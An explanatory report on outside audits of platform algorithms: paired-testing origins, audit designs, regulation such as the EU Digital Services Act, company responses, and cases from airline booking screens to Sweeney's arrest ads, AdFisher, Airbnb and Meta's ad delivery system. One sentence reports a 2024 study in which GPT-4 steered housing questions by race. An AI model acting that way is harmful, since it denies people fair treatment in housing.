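# How platforms have responded to outside audits of their algorithms

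## What an outside audit is and what counts as a fix

An outside audit is a systematic test of a company's algorithm by people the company does not employ. US regulators did something similar in the 1980s when they investigated how an airline's booking system ranked flights. From about 2010, academics, journalists and campaigners ran such tests on search engines, and later on the software that picks advertisements, recommends videos, removes posts and recognizes faces. Some companies repaired the fault the auditors found. Others disputed the method, dropped the product, blocked the auditors' access or never replied. Outsiders often struggle to tell which of these happened, because the company controls the system and most of the evidence about it.

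### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The method comes from civil rights work in the United States. A tenant whom a landlord turns away rarely learns how the landlord treated anyone else, and paired testing supplies the missing comparison. Two testers who differ in one trait, such as race, approach the same agent about the same home. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace the practice to partnerships between scholars and community groups in the 1950s. The organizers draw a random sample of advertised homes, train the testers, and give each pair similar incomes and household details that suit the home in question. The testers visit separately, and each writes down what the agent said and showed, without speaking to the other. For the first national study, HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979),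 about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped for housing in 40 metropolitan areas. (HUD is the US housing department.)

Chance also produces differences between two testers, for instance when someone else rents the apartment between their visits. Researchers therefore count the tests that favor each tester and subtract one count from the other. Oh and Yinger report that in the 2012 national study, the share of tests in which the white homebuyer saw more houses was 9 percentage points higher than the share in which the Black homebuyer saw more.

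A cheaper variant sends a letter, résumé or email instead of a tester and uses the name to signal race. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes the best-known case, in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four varied résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. Researchers can assign names at random, which they cannot do with a tester's race, but they see only the first reply. One review covered more than 100 hiring audits, and only 13 of them followed the process as far as a job offer.

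Neither version of the paired test can detect harm from a rule that applies equally to everyone, according to the National Academies Press' *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*. An agent who demands a large cash deposit from everybody treats the two testers alike, even if the demand shuts out far more Black applicants than white ones.

### Five ways to test a platform

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the audits used in housing research to internet platforms. They noted a large difference from housing audits, which measured how common discrimination was across thousands of landlords, none of whom mattered much individually. A platform audit usually targets a single company, which may fight back. They set out five designs for platform audits.

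Suppose tenants suspect that an apartment site shows fewer listings in expensive neighborhoods to Black users than to white users with the same income.

In a code audit, the auditors read the site's ranking software. They could learn whether the ranking uses race, or a stand-in for it such as zip code, but probably not what results it produces. Sandvig and colleagues point out that nobody writes a line of code telling the program to discriminate, and that bad results may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Expert programmers who could read part of the ranking code for Reddit, the discussion site, disagreed publicly about what it did.

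In a user survey, or "noninvasive user audit", the auditors ask Black and white tenants what the site showed them. Because memory is unreliable, they may instead have the tenants install a browser extension that records the listings, a practice now known as data donation. Either way, the auditors learn what real people see but not why. The Black tenants in the sample may have seen different listings because they searched in other neighborhoods.

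Scraping means sending the site thousands of automated queries and saving the replies. This would produce a good record of which apartments reach the first page. But a script that never logs in has no name or history, so the auditors would miss the treatment that the tenants suspect.

A sock-puppet audit uses software to do paired testing. The auditors invent pairs of accounts with the same income and the same searches, and give one account in each pair a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. If the first account sees fewer expensive listings across many pairs, the name caused the difference. The auditors don't know how large the effect is for real users with years of past clicks. They also have to give the site false data, which Sandvig and colleagues thought so likely to break American computer-crime law that few researchers could use the design.

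In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers run set searches and save the results instead of software. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, largely because a person using a website is much harder to accuse of unauthorized access than a bot is. But testers cost money, and if they log in to their own accounts, their histories affect the results.

Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues varied traits such as race and family status across 168,000 housing questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the model steered people by race.

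### What auditors had tested by 2021

Researchers mostly did not follow the advice about crowdsourcing. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers and found 62 that tested a public algorithm for harmful behavior. Thirty used scraping, 16 used crowdsourcing, 12 used sock puppets and four used a code audit. Three used what Bandy calls a "carrier puppet", in which auditors act on the real system, for example by buying an advertisement and watching whom the platform shows it to.

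The studies were also spread unevenly across companies and types of system. Thirty examined Google, eight examined Facebook, and five each examined Amazon and YouTube. By type of system, 25 studies looked at search, 12 at advertising, eight at recommendation, and five each at pricing and computer vision. Bandy found little on Twitter, LinkedIn or TikTok, and only one study of discrimination by a public language-processing tool. The count leaves out journalism and books, so it particularly understates the work on criminal justice software, where a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica set off much of the debate.

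In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found 67 of Google Search, 31 of YouTube, 5 of TikTok and 2 of Instagram. Three quarters of the studies used English-language material and none examined Hindi, so a platform could behave quite differently in Hindi without any academic auditor noticing.

### Invitation and access

An audit can be uninvited, invited by the company, or required by law. The usual terms, first-, second- and third-party audit, don't clearly separate these cases. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note that a "third-party" auditor is by convention an ostensibly independent body hired for the job, such as a nonprofit that Facebook hired to study its effect on human rights in Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term only for organizations that have no contract with the developer.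 When a company advertises a third-party audit, it may therefore mean one done by a consultant the company hired.

An invited auditor can see more than an uninvited one but may be less free to report what it finds. Raji and colleagues cite the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software firm HireVue, in which HireVue influenced how the results were released. Uninvited auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like, but the company may block their accounts or sue them. When the law requires an audit, the company cannot refuse, though it may still choose and pay the auditor.

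How much an auditor can see is a separate matter. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels:

- Black-box access: the auditor chooses what goes into the system and sees what comes out.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some of the inner workings, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible answers.
- White-box access: the auditor can examine the whole system and, with an AI model, retrain it to look for hidden abilities.
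- Outside-the-box access: the auditor sees material about the system, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

Auditors invited by a company don't always get to examine its systems from the inside. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, the outside testers invited by AI developers had mainly black-box access, meaning they could see a system's outputs but not its inner workings. Uninvited auditors sometimes get internal records through the law. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay, used individuals' legal right to request the data a company holds about them.

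### The rules around an audit

Disclosure norms and data-access rules affect what follows from an audit. A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about whom an auditor tells, and when. Under coordinated disclosure, a norm from computer security, the auditor tells the company privately and sets a date for publication. A data-access rule is a law, contract or company policy that decides what outsiders may collect or receive. Examples include a website's terms of service and the right that the Uber researchers relied on.

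A regulatory hook is an existing legal duty that turns an audit finding into a possible violation. Housing tests show how much difference such a duty can make. According to Vecchione and colleagues, American civic groups in the 1940s and 1950s had no civil rights statute to invoke, so they sometimes took their results to the businesses they had tested and tried to persuade them. Once fair housing laws existed, the same kind of result could serve as evidence in court.

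The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for access to platform data and gives regulators a legal basis to act. It covers online platforms of every size, but its heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the main duties, which are to assess and reduce the risks these services create, undergo independent audits and give researchers data. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and in August 2026 it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. Enforcement starts with requests for information and a formal investigation. The Commission may then issue a preliminary finding, which states a suspected breach and lets the company respond. Meta received one over scam advertisements on December 3, 2026, more than two and a half years after the investigation opened, and may now inspect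 the file and reply in writing, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In a final decision, the Commission can order changes and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The €200 million fine against the shopping platform Temu in May 2026 was the largest to that date, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, a review by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. A company can avoid a fine by offering binding commitments, as TikTok did in December 2025 over its public archive of advertisements. TikTok got up to 12 months to carry them out, with the Commission monitoring, according to the law journal eucrim.

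### How companies respond

If the auditors of the apartment site publish a finding that Black users see fewer expensive listings, the company can respond in roughly eight ways, and it may try several in turn.

- Confirmed fix: the company announces a change, and someone outside then measures the listings and finds that the gap has closed.
- Announced but unverified fix: the company says it has changed the ranking, and nobody outside has checked. After a civil rights audit, Facebook committed itself to a new advertising system, but *AI auditing* (2024) found no information on whether the changes took place.
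- Partial fix: a new measurement shows a smaller gap, or one that has closed in New York and not in Chicago.
- Dispute over method: the company says the auditors tested the wrong thing. Amazon answered a test of its face recognition by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in this way, objecting to a setting that was the product's own default.
- Withdrawal: the company removes the feature. Twitter did so with its automatic photo cropping, as *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) recounts, after users complained of racial bias. The harm stops, and so does any chance of finding out whether a repair would have worked.
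- Cutting off access: the company blocks the auditors' accounts or closes the data tool they used.
- Legal action: the company sues, or threatens to.
- Silence: *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) found owners who took months or even years to acknowledge their critics at all.

The same study describes how companies often deny a problem at first and later retract the denial. It also describes private settlements. Zoom invited a critic of its virtual backgrounds to a call after the critic's tweet went viral. The call may have helped, but the public could not know what Zoom had promised.

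### When a fix is confirmed

A company's announcement is weak evidence of a fix, even when the company is sincere. It describes what engineers changed, which may not change what the audit measured, the results users got. Shen, DeVos and colleagues note in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) that Twitter had tested its cropping tool for bias before release, but users still found the problem because they used the tool in ways the company had not foreseen. A company also chooses the measure it uses to declare success. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a face recognition company that advertised 100% accuracy under the ACLU's test method while facing legal actions over how it had gathered its photographs.

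Somebody therefore has to measure again, which is called a re-audit, but this can also mislead. If the apartment site has worked out which 200 names the auditors used, it can treat those names fairly without changing how it treats everyone else. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) compares this danger to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software recognized emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they ran. The risk is greatest when the company supplies the testing channel. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with no other source cannot detect a company that answers from a well-behaved substitute for its real algorithm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) argues that publishing the exact test and pass mark in advance creates a similar opening, because a platform can then relabel or reword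 content to improve its score without reducing the harm.

Platforms change constantly, and a gap may also shrink without any intent to deceive, because of an unrelated update or because different apartments came on the market.

A confirmed fix is a change in a system's behavior that someone outside the company has measured after the company announced it. This is a fairly undemanding standard, since it does not require proof that the announced repair caused the change or rule out that the company tuned the system to the test. The evidence is stronger if the auditors keep the original measure, so that the results are comparable, but use names and neighborhoods the company has not seen. It is stronger still if donated data from real users agree. In 2019, Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies in Gender Shades, an earlier test of face-analysis software, to see whether the error gaps had narrowed.

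## Early cases: airline booking screens, search ads and Airbnb

### Airline booking screens

In the early 1980s most Americans bought plane tickets from travel agents, who looked up flights on terminals that the airlines supplied. American Airlines owned the largest of these computer reservation systems, SABRE, and United Airlines owned its main rival, Apollo. An agent entered a route and a date, and the system listed the flights of all participating airlines, one screen at a time. A 1982 American Airlines study found that agents chose the flight on the top line more than half the time, and a flight on the first screen 92% of the time.

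An airline that controlled the order in which a booking system listed flights could take bookings from its competitors. Before 1984 the systems listed their owners' flights first, according to *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. An owner could also favor itself less openly, for instance by changing how heavily the ranking formula counted travel time or connections. New York Air began flying from LaGuardia to Detroit in 1981, and its flights soon dropped to the bottom of the list in SABRE, American Airlines' system. Its bookings fell sharply, and it abandoned the route. SABRE also withheld Continental's discount fares on 49 routes where Continental competed with American.

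Rival airlines could see much of this because every agent who typed in the same request saw the same list. The airlines complained to regulators and to Congress. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias. He told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place". American and United also defended the money they made from the systems. According to GAO, they described it as a fair return on risky investment and innovation.

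The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airlines, banned biased displays starting in November 1984. Its rules barred system operators from using an airline's identity to rank flights. Sandvig and colleagues quote an unusually strong disclosure duty in the rules, which required operators to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how much weight they gave each one. United challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985.

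After the crude bias went away, the airlines that owned the systems still earned substantial extra revenue from them, according to a Department of Transportation study that GAO described to Congress. The department, which had taken over the board's duties, attributed this to a "halo effect", in which agents favored the airline whose system they rented and whose staff they dealt with. In 1986, American's SABRE had 42% of the market for reservation systems, while American had 14.5% of the market for air travel. Extra revenue alone can't show whether agents were acting from goodwill or responding to some remaining advantage in the software.

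An airline that owned a booking system often had an internal reservation system that shared hardware and software with the one travel agents used. A later GAO report explained that this could make looking up and booking the owner's flights easier and more reliable than doing the same for other airlines' flights. These differences were harder to observe than the order of flights in a list. The airlines disagreed about how much they mattered, but owners and their rivals generally agreed that they should be eliminated.

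Regulators readopted the rules with changes in 1992. In 1997, thirteen years after the ban, the Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* added two more rules to help agents get a fair and complete display.

The Department of Transportation repealed its rules on airline booking systems in 2004 because by then the airlines had sold their systems and travelers could compare fares online, according to Route Fifty's *Transportation to lift rules on airline reservation systems* (2004). Most of the rules lapsed that January, and the ban on display bias lapsed in July (Department of Transportation, 2004). Travel management companies welcomed deregulation but warned corporate customers to watch for biased displays, according to Business Travel News' *GDSs Rework Pricing As DOT Discards Regulations* (2004).

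The larger airlines then relied on contracts. Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy*, a post on an airline industry blog, describes how American sued the booking system it once owned for failing to show its flights neutrally, as their contract required it to. Smaller airlines without such a clause had less protection. The Department of Transportation (2016) later adopted a narrower rule, which prohibited airlines and ticket agents from biasing flight search results without disclosing it.

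### Arrest ads beside Black names

Every agent could see the list that the airlines had disputed, but by 2012 Google was choosing advertisements separately for each search, so nobody could tell from one screen what other people saw. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, came across a problem with these advertisements when a colleague searched for her name and got one headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells background reports compiled from public records. Sweeney had never been arrested, and when she paid the company's fee, she found that it had no arrest record for anyone with her name. When the colleague, a white man named Adam Tanner, searched for his own name, he got an advertisement from the same company that didn't mention arrest.

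In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) first established which names signal race. She took 63 first names from earlier research on birth records, including names that Bertrand and Mullainathan had used in their résumé study, and collected 2,184 full names of real people who had them. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with "Black-identifying" names appeared Black and 96% of those with "white-identifying" names appeared white. In September and October 2012 she searched for every full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's history before each search so that earlier searches would not affect the results.

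| Instant Checkmate ads | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com: ads shown | 488 | 638 |
| Reuters.com: share mentioning arrest | 60% | 48% |
| Google.com: ads shown | 366 | 66 |
| Google.com: share suggesting arrest | 92% | 80% |

Both gaps in wording were statistically significant. The widely reported claim that a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to get an arrest ad comes from the Reuters figures, since 60% is a quarter more than 48%. On Google.com, the difference in the number of ads was more striking than the difference in wording. Black-identifying names drew more than five times as many Instant Checkmate ads as white-identifying names, even though the sample had fewer Black-identifying names (835 compared with 1,349). There were exceptions to the pattern, such as Dustin, a mostly white name. On Reuters.com, 81% of the ads for people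 called Dustin mentioned arrest.

The ads did not match actual arrest records either. Instant Checkmate had arrest records for three women named Jill whom Sweeney looked up, but the ads for all three were neutral.

Sweeney could not say who was responsible for the skew. An advertiser gave Google the names it wanted to match, several possible ad texts and the price it would pay for a click. Google at first showed the texts equally often, then favored whichever got more clicks. Suppose Instant Checkmate supplied the same neutral text and the same arrest text for every name. If people searching for "Latisha" clicked the arrest text slightly more often than people searching for "Jill" did, Google's software would learn to show it more often for Latisha, and the skew would appear without either company choosing it. An outside observer would see the same pattern if Instant Checkmate had supplied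 more arrest texts for Black-identifying names. Sweeney also raised the possibility that Google's methods for storing ads close to users favored texts it had already loaded.

Instant Checkmate's founders and their lawyer joined a conference call with Sweeney in December 2012, a month after The Harvard Crimson (2012) reported on a public talk about the findings. They said the company grouped its ad texts by last name, not first name. Sweeney thanks Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats", but doesn't name who made them. When the paper came out, Google told the BBC (*Google searches expose racial bias, says study of names*) that it "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose the keywords that trigger their ads. Instant Checkmate said it had no technology that could connect a name with a race.

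Both statements could be true and the gap could still exist, because neither company addressed what the click-learning software had done.

Nobody announced a fix, and the later checks were informal. About a week after publication, a reporter tried three of the names from the paper and no longer saw arrest ads, according to HuffPost's *Google's Online Ad Results Guilty Of Racial Profiling, According To New Study*. Sweeney also ran searches and still found them. Three names are far too few to show whether the ads had changed, because the ads for a single name vary from one search to the next. On March 25, 2013, Sweeney noted that the ads had disappeared from Reuters.com, but a random check the next day found arrest ads on other sites that carried Google's advertising. Nobody is known to have repeated the full test of 2,184 names, so no fix has been confirmed.

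Regulators also had no rule that covered the finding. US employment regulators treat a hiring practice as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. Sweeney counted a neutral ad as a success and got ratios of 77% on Reuters.com and 40% on Google.com, both below the threshold. But the rule did not apply, because an advertisement is not a hiring decision.

Instant Checkmate did get into legal trouble, but over matters unrelated to race. In 2014 it paid a $525,000 fine to settle charges from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, under the law on credit reports. In 2023 it and a sister company agreed to pay $5.8 million. The FTC said they had told customers that people had criminal or arrest records when those people had only traffic tickets.

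### Job ads for simulated men and women

Sweeney had to notice the word "arrested" before she could count how often it appeared. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduced AdFisher, a tool that ran sock-puppet audits with automated browsers and could find differences without being told what to look for.

In the main gender experiment, in May 2014, AdFisher started 1,000 browsers in batches of ten. It randomly set half of them to "male" and half to "female" on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see and edit what Google had inferred about them. Every browser then visited 100 popular employment sites and collected the ads that Google placed on the Times of India's website. AdFisher trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, on the ads from 900 of the browsers. From ads alone, the classifier correctly predicted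 the gender setting of the other 100 browsers 93% of the time. To test whether luck could explain this, AdFisher shuffled the gender labels within the batches a million times, and found that the classifier would almost never have done as well with the shuffled labels.

The ads that best distinguished the simulated men from the simulated women came from a career coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed them 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women.

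This was the only one of five gender experiments to find a significant difference. When the team repeated it in July, the classifier did little better than chance, and the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to men, but that was too few to prove anything. The May result is strong evidence that one advertiser's campaign reached far more men than women on one site, but weak evidence about job advertising on Google in general. The July drop cannot have been a response to the paper, which was not yet public. If the paper had come out between the two tests, the same drop could easily have been mistaken for a fix.

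At least three causes could have produced the May result:

- The advertiser may have asked Google to show the ads to men, which Google's policies allowed.
- Other advertisers may have bid more to reach women, so that the coaching company lost those auctions even if it had no preference.
- Google's software may have predicted that men were more likely to click.

To separate these, an auditor would need the advertiser's settings, the competing bids and Google's predictions. Datta and colleagues had none of them and declined to blame anyone. They noted that Google and the advertiser each had enough information to check the other.

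Google said publicly in 2015 that advertisers could choose their audience within its policies. The president of the coaching company told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* that he was unsure how the ads had skewed toward men, though the company did look for clients over 45 with executive experience and high pay. Those preferences could produce a skew without any mention of gender. For a 2018 follow-up paper, members of the AdFisher team placed job ads themselves and found that Google let them choose the audience by gender. This showed that Google's explanation was possible, but not that it was correct.

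Google announced in 2020 that it would stop US and Canadian advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by gender, age or zip code. In 2021 *The Markup*, a news site that investigates technology, found that employers could still exclude people whose gender Google listed as "unknown", a group that included nonbinary users. Google said it would fix this. Even a complete ban on targeting would address only the first of the three causes. Researchers who later bought their own ads on Facebook found that delivery was skewed even when they had not asked for it.

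AdFisher's tests of Google's privacy controls gave more stable results. Five hundred browsers visited websites about substance abuse and afterwards received ads for a rehabilitation center 3,309 times, while a control group received none. The Ad Settings page, which was supposed to explain such choices, listed no interests for any of the browsers. The difference in ads appeared again in three repeats in July. Datta and colleagues suspected "remarketing", in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its site, and pointed out that Google's policy forbade remarketing based on health information. The page did give users some control, since the number of dating ads fell from 109 to 34 when an interest in online dating was deleted there. But a user who trusted the page as a full account of what Google knew would have been misled, and only an outside comparison could reveal this.

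### Airbnb

An outsider could be much surer of the cause on Airbnb, the home rental site, where hosts saw each guest's name and photograph before deciding whether to accept them. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), the economists Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent booking requests in July 2015 to about 6,400 hosts in Baltimore, Dallas, Los Angeles, St. Louis and Washington. The requests came from 20 guest accounts that had no photographs and were identical except for the name. As in Sweeney's study, the names came from the list that Bertrand and Mullainathan had used.

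Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and about 42% of those from guests with distinctively Black names. The gap appeared both among hosts who shared their homes and among those who let several properties. It largely disappeared among hosts who had a review from an earlier Black guest, which suggests that only some hosts were responsible. Discrimination also cost hosts money, since those who turned down a Black guest found a replacement only about a third of the time.

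The economists blamed the site's design as well as the hosts. Hotels on booking sites don't approve each guest by name and face, and the economists suggested that Airbnb could hide both from hosts. Meanwhile, Black users were describing their rejections under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack.

Airbnb did not dispute the finding. It hired Laura Murphy, a former head of the ACLU's Washington office, to lead a review, which it published in September 2016. Brian Chesky, the chief executive, apologized for being slow to act. The company required every user to agree not to discriminate and offered to find another place for guests who faced discrimination. It set a target of one million listings with Instant Book, a setting that lets guests book without the host's approval. It kept names and photographs, which it considered important for trust between strangers, but said it would experiment with making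 photographs less prominent.

Airbnb made larger changes to the display later. From late 2018, hosts saw a guest's photograph only after accepting the booking. From January 2022, hosts saw only a guest's initials until they confirmed the stay, but this applied only to guests who lived in Oregon. The Oregon change followed a settlement with Black women in Portland who had sued under the state's civil rights law.

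Airbnb began measuring the racial gap in booking success in 2020 through Project Lighthouse, which it developed with the civil rights group Color of Change. Airbnb does not ask guests their race, so an outside contractor judged each guest's perceived race from their first name and photograph, and Airbnb removed identifying details before analyzing the results. It published its first figures in December 2022. In 2021, guests perceived as white succeeded in 94.1% of their booking attempts, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black.

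The difference between this gap of 2.7 percentage points and the 8 points of 2015 doesn't show how much the reforms helped, because the two figures measure different things. Project Lighthouse counted real guests all over the United States, including those who used Instant Book and never needed a host's approval. The 2015 requests all came from new accounts with no reviews, and reviews seem to matter a great deal. In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (2020), Cui, Li and Zhang sent requests to 1,801 Airbnb hosts and found a racial gap of 19 percentage points for guests without reviews. With one positive review, the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Airbnb's average could therefore be small even if hosts treated first-time Black guests as badly as before. Project Lighthouse also started four years after the reforms, so it has no figure from before them.

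No outsider is known to have confirmed the improvement. Doing so would require repeating the 2015 experiment in the same five cities with new names and accounts. California came closest to arranging independent tests. In a 2017 agreement, Airbnb allowed the state's civil rights agency to send testers to certain hosts who had been the subject of complaints, but no results are known to have been published. Any host can see the changes to photographs and initials, but their effect on acceptance is known only from Airbnb's own data.

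## Facebook's housing, job and credit ads, 2016–2026

In 2016, landlords advertising on Facebook could choose from a menu of ethnic groups to exclude from their ad's audience. That October, ProPublica bought a housing ad and excluded people whom Facebook associated with certain ethnic groups, including African Americans. Facebook accepted the ad. Early tests of Google's ads had found skewed results but could not determine who caused them. In this case the cause was clear, because Facebook had offered the exclusion as an option and the advertiser had selected it.

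Facebook soon promised a system to catch and review ads that discriminated illegally. ProPublica tested Facebook again a year later and could still hide ads from African Americans, Muslims, mothers of high school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps. It later found companies running job ads that women and older workers could not see.

### The 2019 settlement

The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organization, and other groups sued Facebook, which settled in March 2019 and agreed to set up a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads. Search Engine Journal reported that advertisers using the portal could no longer choose their audience by age, gender, zip code or "multicultural affinity", or by any detailed option that appeared to relate to a legally protected trait. In December 2019, Facebook also began publishing all active housing ads in a searchable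 archive. Outsiders could look up a landlord's ads there, but the archive did not show the race of the people who saw them.

The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that took an advertiser's list of people, such as its existing customers, and found other Facebook users who resembled them. If a landlord's tenants were mostly white, the users it found might be too. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced the tool with "Special Ad Audiences", which searched for similar people without using traits such as gender.

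### Skew that the advertiser did not ask for

An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see a Facebook ad, which is called targeting. Facebook's software then chooses which of those people get the ad, which is called delivery. ProPublica's early tests examined targeting, and a company can fix targeting by removing options from a menu. Delivery is harder to test because a skewed audience may have several causes, as with the coaching ads that Google showed mostly to simulated men.

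Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first method that could isolate Facebook's part in determining who sees an ad. Ali's team ran pairs of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and varied only what the ad showed. Both ads then faced the same competition and the same mix of people online, so if one reached more men, the difference had to come from how the platform's software treated the content. The people reached differed by gender and race, even though the targeting was neutral.

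ProPublica, which worked with researchers from Northeastern University and the nonprofit Upturn, gives the example of an ad for a janitor's job. The number of women who saw it depended partly on how Facebook's software interpreted its picture and text. An employer who wanted a mixed pool of applicants could therefore fail to reach one, which surprised some of the advertisers ProPublica interviewed.

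Sapiezynski and colleagues also tested Special Ad Audiences, the replacement for Lookalike Audiences, and found that it still reproduced demographic bias. Facebook had removed gender and race from the software's inputs, as the 2019 settlement required, but this did little because other information about a user, such as the pages they like, can stand in for both.

In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed a test to rule out differences in qualifications, an explanation a company could otherwise offer for gender skew in job ads. If more men than women hold a truck driver's license, for example, an ad for truck drivers might reasonably reach more men. They paired ads for jobs that needed similar qualifications at companies whose workforces had different shares of men and women, such as delivery work for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook's ad delivery followed the existing gender pattern,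 which qualifications could not explain. The same test found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that ad auctions do not inevitably produce it. Imana and colleagues (2025) note that results like these may point to violations of employment law.

### The Fair Housing Act as regulatory hook

When Sweeney found arrest ads beside Black names, no regulator had a rule that clearly applied. For housing ads, regulators had the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. The housing department, HUD, can open a case without waiting for a victim to complain, and it did so against Facebook in August 2018. In March 2019, the same month as the private settlement, HUD formally charged Facebook with discrimination in both ad targeting and ad delivery. The main academic papers on delivery appeared after HUD filed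 its complaint, so they did not start the case, but they gave outsiders a way to check the claim about delivery, which nobody could do by looking at Facebook's menu of targeting options.

Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge, which moved the case to the Justice Department. The two sides postponed the deadline for a lawsuit while they negotiated for about three years. The department sued in June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. By then Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta.

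*Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three practices that the U.S. Department of Justice challenged: targeting options that relied on protected traits, the Lookalike and Special Ad Audience tools, and the delivery software. The department argued "disparate treatment," meaning that Meta deliberately sorted users by protected traits and built software that used them. It also argued "disparate impact," meaning that the practices affected groups differently, whatever their purpose. The second argument matters for software because an outside test can show that an ad reached groups at different rates but can rarely show what the engineers intended. The case was the department's first against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. No court ruled on either argument, and Meta denied wrongdoing.

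Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The threat of a trial gave the U.S. Department of Justice more leverage. Under the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had until the end of 2022 to build a new delivery system and agree with the department on numerical targets for it, and had to report its progress every month in the meantime. Without an agreement on targets, the settlement would lapse and the department could continue its case. Otherwise, the settlement would last four years under a judge's supervision.

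Meta also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and it chose to drop the tool for job and credit ads as well. In *Updating special ad audiences for housing employment and credit advertisers* (2022), Meta called the tool "an early way to address concerns" and said it would focus on newer methods.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's new method, the Variance Reduction System (VRS), compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did, and adjusts the bidding while the ad is running.

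The system starts with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the ads this audience saw in that period. If the audience were one man who had seen 300 ads and one woman who had seen 100, the eligible ratio would be 0.75 for men and 0.25 for women. The system's target is therefore weighted toward Meta's heaviest users and may differ from the population of the city where the apartment is.

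Once the ad is running, Meta calculates the *delivery ratio*, the share of the ad's own impressions that has gone to each group. An impression is one showing of the ad, so one person can account for many.

*Variance* measures the distance between the two ratios. For each group, Meta subtracts one ratio from the other and ignores the sign. It adds up the results and divides by two. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, but the ad has gone 0.4 to men and 0.6 to women, the variance is:

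½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1

This means 10% of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men for the ratios to match. The formula divides by two because each moved impression changes both groups' shares.

Meta calculates a separate variance for race, using four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. It takes a user's sex from their profile, but it has no record of race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

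To bring the variance down, the system changes the ad's chances in Meta's auctions. Whenever there is space for an ad on someone's screen, the ads aimed at that person compete on this score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. It is one possible source of skew, because an ad that Meta expects men to click more often scores higher when the viewer is a man. The VRS counters skew by multiplying the bid. For example, with invented numbers, a housing ad with a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02 has a total value of 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12, and loses to a rival at 0.13. If the ad has reached too few women and the viewer is probably a woman, the VRS might multiply the bid by 1.2. This raises the total to 0.14,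 and the ad wins.

The software that picks the direction of the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance figures, but not the viewer's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system works, the effect is the same as if Meta had used sex and race directly.

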